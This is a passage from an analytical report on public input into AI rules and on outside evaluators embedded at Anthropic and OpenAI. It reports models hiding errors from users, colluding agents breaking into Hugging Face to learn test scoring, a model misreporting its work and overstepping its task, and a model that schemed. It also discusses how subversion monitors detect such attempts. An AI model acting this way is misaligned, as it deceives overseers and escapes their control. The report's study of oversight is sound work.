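The models were equally capable, and the public's model was less biased, especially about disability. The human ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The researchers label the harmlessness score "harmfulness" in one place. If their discussion of it is right, raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, the measure closest to safety, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

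The bias result also needs care because BBQ asks questions that the information given does not settle, such as which of two people is bad with computers when nothing indicates either. A model that more readily answers that it cannot tell will look less biased. The public's model did decline to give political opinions more often. As a result, its answers resembled those of every American political group less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Participants may have wanted this, since many of their principles called for impartiality, but it shows that following the public's wishes can make a model's answers less like the public's own.

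Some individual answers changed markedly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution replied that it had no view, while the model trained on the public's constitution explained that the landings were real. But the public had also asked for a model that learns from its mistakes, and the public's model falsely claimed to learn continuously from new data when asked whether it could learn new things. The other model correctly said that it did not. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

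The experiment is good evidence that changing the constitution changes the model. It is weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, because Anthropic's staff could have written principles about disability and objectivity themselves. Still, the public's constitution had a specific principle on accessibility and the staff's did not, which is modest evidence that participants contributed something the developer had missed. Researchers could measure how much of the effect depends on who writes the principles by training a third model on a staff-written constitution with the same length and positive tone as the public's.

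Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. The public's model was an experiment rather than a product, and according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

### OpenAI asks a thousand people

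OpenAI used public input to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which it already applied to its products. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts. All of them could read English. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking, so they judged examples instead of voting on general principles.

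OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and less often on politics, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI acknowledges that this agreement may partly reflect the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than people's support for the company's rules.

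The company looked for changes to the Spec that would close the gaps. In one method a reasoning model proposed them, and in the other a researcher did. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes three of the outcomes:

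| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content written for a broad audience | Adopted |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling its participants, who saw only one conversation at a time. A political message that seems harmless there could be dangerous if someone sends a million versions of it. Participants also judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety. But they were only consulted, and OpenAI accepted just one of the listed changes, a clarification. In October 2025, less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in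 *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. The timing alone does not show that the survey influenced this decision.

OpenAI's account of the project describes changes to a document but doesn't compare how models behaved before and after those changes. It is therefore weaker evidence that participation changed behaviour than Anthropic's experiment, even though the rules are for real products.

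A follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made such a comparison easier. It published about 15,000 criteria, many written by the participants, for judging answers to 986 prompts. The criteria sometimes conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted relevant Islamic context. In a test with 982 people, a given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. A developer who trained a model on such scores would therefore please the average participant more reliably than any particular one. Hitzig and colleagues warn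 that the shorter version of their criteria often reflects the dominant views in the group.

### Clinicians and conversations about distress

Outside experts seem to have had a larger effect on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise OpenAI and help evaluate its models. By October, when OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts had worked on the project. According to HODL FM, they included psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who helped define how the model should behave and evaluated its responses.

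OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and reported that responses falling short of its standard had become 65 to 80 per cent less common, depending on the subject. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of acceptable responses in tests rose from 27 to 92 per cent on psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent on suicide.

The overall reduction of 65 to 80 per cent in unacceptable responses does not establish what share remained unacceptable. If 10 per cent of responses were unacceptable before the update, between 2 and 3.5 per cent would be unacceptable after it. The German news site heise online, in *ChatGPT*, therefore wrongly inferred from the reduction that more than 20 per cent of responses still fell short. In OpenAI's tests, about one response in twelve on psychosis and one in eleven on suicide remained unacceptable,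 but OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts, so these are not the rates in ordinary use.

All these figures come from OpenAI, and no outside group appears to have repeated the measurement. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the company relied on expert review and its own detailed guides to good and bad responses. This is a sensible way to train a model, but OpenAI set the standard, trained the model to meet it and reported the score. Clinicians who had no part in the project could check the result by grading old and new responses to the same conversations, without knowing which model wrote them.

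The improvement is too large to dismiss, particularly on psychosis. It is less clear how much the clinicians contributed to it. Even without them, OpenAI would have needed a standard to train against, and its staff could have written one from published medical guidance. The clinicians probably made the standard better, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without their advice.

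Establishing whether fewer people came to harm is harder still. According to Becker's, OpenAI estimates that such conversations involve between 0.07 and 0.15 per cent of weekly users. Serious harm would be much rarer. Suppose that, with the old model, one user in 100,000 suffers serious harm in a year because of a conversation, and that the update halves this rate. Researchers would have to follow about 4.7 million users of each version for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a very large number of users could supply that data, so outsiders would need its help.

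Long conversations are also a problem because signs of danger may build up gradually. In a later account, OpenAI says it has updated ChatGPT to help it notice such signs and has worked with mental health and safety experts for more than two years. It has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. A court in California has combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. The lawsuits may reveal individual cases, but they can't show whether harm has become more or less common since the update.

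### Consultation on Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why, which it did not build from public votes. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers but do not mention a public vote. The outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Without a list of the experts' suggestions and what Anthropic did with them, outsiders cannot tell how much the experts influenced the constitution.

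In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also consulted Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and Mormon leaders at a round table in New York. Turkmenistan Live's Russian-language article *Anthropic обсудила этику ИИ с представителями мировых религий* (2026) reported in May that the companies had published no specific recommendations from the meetings and that Anthropic had not disclosed how they might affect Claude.

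Publication let outsiders criticise the finished text, as Anthropic had said it hoped they would. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, urged the company to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argued that Anthropic should have produced a version that was easier for the public to follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, pointed out that the document does not specify who must approve amendments. He thought it too early to make the document hard to change. He suggested that Anthropic always consult the document's lead author and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and announce publicly when it overrules either, but this would give no formal role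 to anyone outside the company.

### Is a little participation better than none?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people only for show, to make its decisions look fair. They observe that many people already contribute to AI without having any say in it, such as workers who label images and web users who train models by solving CAPTCHAs. They want developers to treat these contributions as work by asking for consent, offering an alternative and paying those who take part. A developer that invites 1,000 people to discuss its principles may still owe something to the many more whose work went into the model.

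They also see a conflict between participation and scale. Good participation depends on a particular place and group, whereas a technology company makes money by selling the same product everywhere. Collective Constitutional AI has this problem because its participants were Americans who follow AI news, and they cannot speak for users in Kenya or Japan. OpenAI's sample was more international but still small, and it left out people who could not read English. One possible answer, which OpenAI has suggested as future work, is to have several sets of default behaviour for people with different values. That would work better for disagreements about tone or politics than for those about safety, where one community's permissive settings could endanger people elsewhere.

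Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use participation to give their power an appearance of consent, as British colonial administrators did by ruling through local chiefs. They also fear that companies could offer it as a substitute for regulation and democratic government. They still want more participation in AI, provided that it benefits the communities taking part. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google when they wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

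Some of the practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest efforts. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues agree that participation need not be all or nothing and that full control by participants is not the right goal for every project. But they reject the idea that any amount must help, because a token exercise can use up people's time and replace a more serious one. They recommend that teams state at the start which decisions participants can influence and how much weight their views will have.

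The strongest case for the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI may be that they make a company's rules easier to challenge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the scattered judgements of paid raters. Both companies also published data from their participants, so others can check how the researchers interpreted it. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people may accept rules they dislike if the procedure was fair. This is plausible, but neither project tested whether participants accepted the final rules. OpenAI lists greater legitimacy among its goals but admits that it never showed participants its final proposals. It could easily have asked them, since 685 of the original participants came back for the follow-up study.

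OpenAI would not have had to follow even a good answer from those 685 people. The Scandinavian workers had unions that could bargain with employers over how to introduce a new system. People who rank chatbot answers for an afternoon have no comparable organisation, and the company can overrule them without negotiating.

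## What can evaluators working inside an AI company see, publish and change?

Members of the public who rank chatbot answers see a small part of what a model does and nothing of how the company trains it or uses it internally. Evaluators embedded in the company can see much more. Anthropic and OpenAI set up programmes for them in autumn 2026, after a few shorter pilots. The terms of these programmes are fairly well documented, but most of the evaluators have barely started work.

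### What tests of a finished model miss

Outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release. A January 2025 publication listed in the evaluator METR's *Updates* argues that such testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. A developer's staff may give a new model access to code and computers long before release, and training can teach a model bad habits. OpenAI found, for example, that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites this finding as background to one of the new pilots. Someone who tests only the finished model may miss both the instructions and whatever in the training encouraged them.

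In the best-known example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR's brief investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. An outsider questioning a single copy of the model would have had little chance of discovering this.

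The case strongly supports letting outsiders read internal records after an incident. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator working inside OpenAI would have prevented the attack, since the company's own staff did not stop it in time.

### Four companies share their internal models

Before any evaluator was based permanently inside a company, METR tried an arrangement that covered more companies in less depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to models they were using internally, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR offered the companies a "silent exit", which let them withdraw without a public announcement.

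METR acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these compromises is reasonable on its own. But they all tend to make the report milder than what the evaluators saw, and a regulator or customer might have found the comparisons the most useful part. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

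### From September's promises to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed bringing outside evaluators into the laboratories. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

In negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to the Reuters report carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This conflict is hard to resolve because the information a company most wants to keep from its rivals, such as why its models are improving, may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking for private interviews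 with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is creating three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
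- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to that of employees.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. SecureBio, a biological risk non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

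OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and METR had already tested its models from outside. Transluce, a research organisation, evaluates OpenAI's own evaluations under its agreement. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. OpenAI links the pilots to a White House agreement on independent assessment, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

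The table compares these arrangements with an earlier METR assessment at Anthropic, which ran from August to October under separate terms.

| Evaluator and company | Staff, length and payment | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff; 11 weeks; no payment, but free use of AI models | Internal test scores, computing, headcount and surveys; about 15 interviews | Its own conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
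| METR at Anthropic, embedded programme | Six staff; no payment | Most systems open to Anthropic's risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow review | Material on chemical and biological weapons risks | Only what Anthropic approves |
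| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments; no payment | Checkpoints, transcripts and misbehaviour records from one large training run | Report to come |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Alignment tests used in post-training, their results and selected models | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
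| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | The internal activity of models during training | Lessons as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

A few evaluators cannot read everything a large developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says the company should add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns a security company, was much more enthusiastic and called the arrangement the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

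Some evaluations take much more labour than others. METR's August-to-October assessment took about 28 person-weeks. If Apollo's six staff work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks on a narrower set of questions. A narrow scope lets a small team examine one question thoroughly, but it also makes the company's choice of question more important.

### Apollo's four claims

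Apollo's pilot is the most clearly specified. It concerns subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer's intentions, such as by weakening the safeguards on a future version. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length, the four claims Apollo will assess are roughly these:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
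2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

To assess the first claim, Apollo can examine training data, the rewards given to models and their written reasoning, where OpenAI has kept it. It can also test checkpoints from different stages of training, which might show when an unwanted behavior first appeared. An outsider with only the finished model can do none of this. Assessing the second claim is closest to ordinary red-teaming and carries the same risk that the model detects it is being tested.

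The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that, before monitoring, there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has attempted subversion, and the monitors then find nothing. The chance falls to about 2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.82) if the monitors would catch 90 per cent of such attempts, but only to about 15 per cent (0.14 ÷ 0.94) if they would catch 30 per cent. A clean record from a weak monitor is therefore little reassurance, and it makes sense for one team to study both claims.

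Together the claims could support a fairly strong conclusion, but only about the models and periods that OpenAI and Apollo agree on. OpenAI can also withhold information if supplying it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, which will help readers judge how much these limits mattered.

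### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had ignored a warning during training, Apollo could look for the warning in the training records and publish the finding if it was there. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

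There is a case for the rule, since employees can be mistaken and a company may reasonably object to an official-looking report based on a casual remark. But a request for attestation might reveal who had talked, particularly if only a few people knew. And a reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm something will not know whether it was trivial or alarming.

OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

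Whether employees can approach an evaluator privately may matter more than how many of them the evaluator interviews. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 15 employees at random has about a 14 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the ten, and if the company picks the 15, the chance may be zero. If employees can approach the evaluator privately, and each of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the evaluator has about an 89 per cent chance of hearing about the problem. If employees have to involve the company, and this lowers each one's chance of coming forward to 2 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the problem falls to about 18 per cent.

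Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who had no access to Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

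Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni had his own dispute with the company, but the announced terms support his account of what Altman promised.

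Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and their projects worthwhile. His main objection is that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the incidents it wanted to analyse. Its project instead covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is narrower than METR proposed. Within that run, though, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests may have missed.

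OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a process to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, the company's frontier assurances lead, said that evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of the material within each project's scope, but Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees do not normally need a new agreement for every question they want to investigate.

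### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most substantial result so far from this kind of access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI doing research and development, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

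METR's work began well before the new embedded programme and was separate from it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment is still the best available evidence of what evaluators can learn from a developer's internal data.

According to METR's summary of its access, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, historical data on how efficiently it trained models, records of its computing use and its spending on AI agents, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data and commented on the analysis. Interviews covered a wide but predefined range of subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information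 it considered too sensitive.

For its main measurement, METR compared the growth of AECI since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. The figures below come partly from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
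|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Growth of 1.9 times means Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes another of METR's cautions, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic.

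METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, a simple reading of that guess is that it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

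Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the two numbers are compatible. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the company's work overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

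METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it had little confidence in this conclusion.

### A private report and a public one

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

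The public statement was therefore not false, but it would have led most readers to imagine a number well below 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have had much less reason to suspect this.

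### The evidence readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

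McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster, worsening the risk METR was studying. This argument is serious, but also convenient for a company with strong commercial reasons for secrecy. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the removed material would have helped a rival.

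The right to disclose redactions makes it difficult for a company to reverse a finding by quietly removing the evidence, but it does not protect readers from the evaluator's mistakes. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole, so a second opinion would be especially valuable. Another evaluator could read the full report and publish only whether it agreed with METR and how confidently. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

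The embedded programme's terms are stricter on Anthropic, which can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. The effect of this limit will depend on how the company interprets those categories. One of them is model architecture, and an explanation of why progress has accelerated might easily touch on it.

### Has any engineering decision changed?

The clearest engineering change followed a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer, in which METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found flaws in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched them, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Patching is the third of the five steps from a reported flaw to less harm.

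METR's November assessment has had no comparable effect. McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions and promised both new steps on safety and security and a report with Anthropic's own analysis, but he did not attribute those steps to METR. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown does not show that evaluators changed the company's mind either, because it appeared in September, when METR was halfway through its work and had published none of it. Such an evaluation could still influence engineering indirectly, if legislators or customers act on it. METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and by that standard the assessment achieved a good deal.

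Of the current pilots, Goodfire's is the most likely to change a model, because OpenAI's researchers are supposed to use its findings to make safety improvements. It also looks the least like independent oversight, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that the firm values being a separate company.

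Transluce's intended second phase may provide better evidence on this question, because OpenAI plans to give Transluce information about how test results inform decisions to release models. Transluce might then be able to find out whether a poor result has ever delayed a release or led to more training, though the public will learn this only if the terms allow publication. A developer could also publish a dated list of each embedded evaluator's findings and its own responses to them, much as OpenAI did for the 22 recommendations on gpt-oss.

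### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter setting out what they considered the minimum terms. It was published on 18 September, before either company had announced its programme. The signatories, who disagree about much else, include Arvind Narayanan of "AI as Normal Technology", Daniel Kokotajlo of the "AI 2027" team, and Joy Buolamwini, whose organisation campaigns against biased algorithms. Employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, in a personal capacity. These employees know the work well, but they were also helping to write the terms under which their own organisations might operate.

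The conditions, somewhat condensed, compare with the actual arrangements as follows.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, editorial control and no other significant business with the company | Largely met | Doubtful for Faculty; SecureBio needs approval to publish | Better for Apollo than for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise and views | METR alone has this level of access | Partly met, with biology and general testing covered | Four organisations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
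| Openness about methods, findings and access, with limited redactions | Largely met on paper | Not met in the first tier | Partly met; strict limits on employees' statements and internal models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Donations protect its budget but not its access | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Mostly met, except for model architecture | Not met | Not met |

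The fourth condition, protection for evaluators, is the hardest to judge from outside because it matters only once an evaluator has found something damaging. The letter calls for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unwelcome report. It also calls for evaluators to have direct access to the company's board, which could help when they disagree with managers about a redaction.

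A company could comply fully with the letter and still publish a report whose central evidence nobody outside can examine. The letter permits redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, security or public safety, provided the process is limited in time. Anthropic's reasons for removing most of METR's best evidence fit those categories. The signatories say that embedding should complement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers and greater public transparency.

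### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Accenture conflicts most clearly with the letter's first condition. In December 2025, ten months before the embedded programme, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture to form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the models that its subsidiary Faculty is supposed to evaluate. An embarrassing report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales, though this does not mean that Faculty will soften its findings, and its people may be very good at finding flaws. Anthropic describes its partnerships other than METR's as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so less depends on Faculty's independence for now.

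Donations fund METR, which does not accept payment from AI companies. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Some critics also doubt METR's independence because of an indirect link to Anthropic through past funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. In 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $1.5 million. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. The connection is worth knowing about, but an old grant to a predecessor organisation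 is weak evidence of how METR treats Anthropic now.

METR's published work is better evidence. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected that a survey of employees was too small and crudely worded to show much about the overall risk, and that the argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November it found that the next report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that was protecting Anthropic would probably not have published either finding.

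Dependence on access is harder to dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill may also lose access to its models. This can affect what the evaluator writes even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report describes the sort of concessions an evaluator may make to get companies to take part, including silent exits and a reluctance to contest redactions. METR had more money and a stronger reputation when it obtained better terms from Anthropic in October, but at OpenAI it had to accept a narrower investigation than it had proposed.

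## What power and protection do critics have after they find a problem?

METR may publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them. In most such arrangements, testers report a problem, and the developer's managers decide whether to fix the model, release it anyway or drop it. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to decide against a release. Test results have since delayed or stopped a few releases, but most of those results came from the developers' own staff.

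### Releases that test results held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety involves trade-offs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but Jain thought this did not make up for its faults.

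Insiders produced these results, though outsiders may have helped indirectly. METR had published its account of the Hugging Face break-in about a month earlier, and OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model. Shelving it protected customers, but a developer can still use an unreleased model internally, and the break-in began with such use.

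OpenAI had also postponed the release of its downloadable models, gpt-oss, in July 2025. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. It released the models on 5 August.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, found that an early version of the model often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. The company also wrote that Apollo's findings mostly matched what its own staff had seen, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

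### Releases that went ahead

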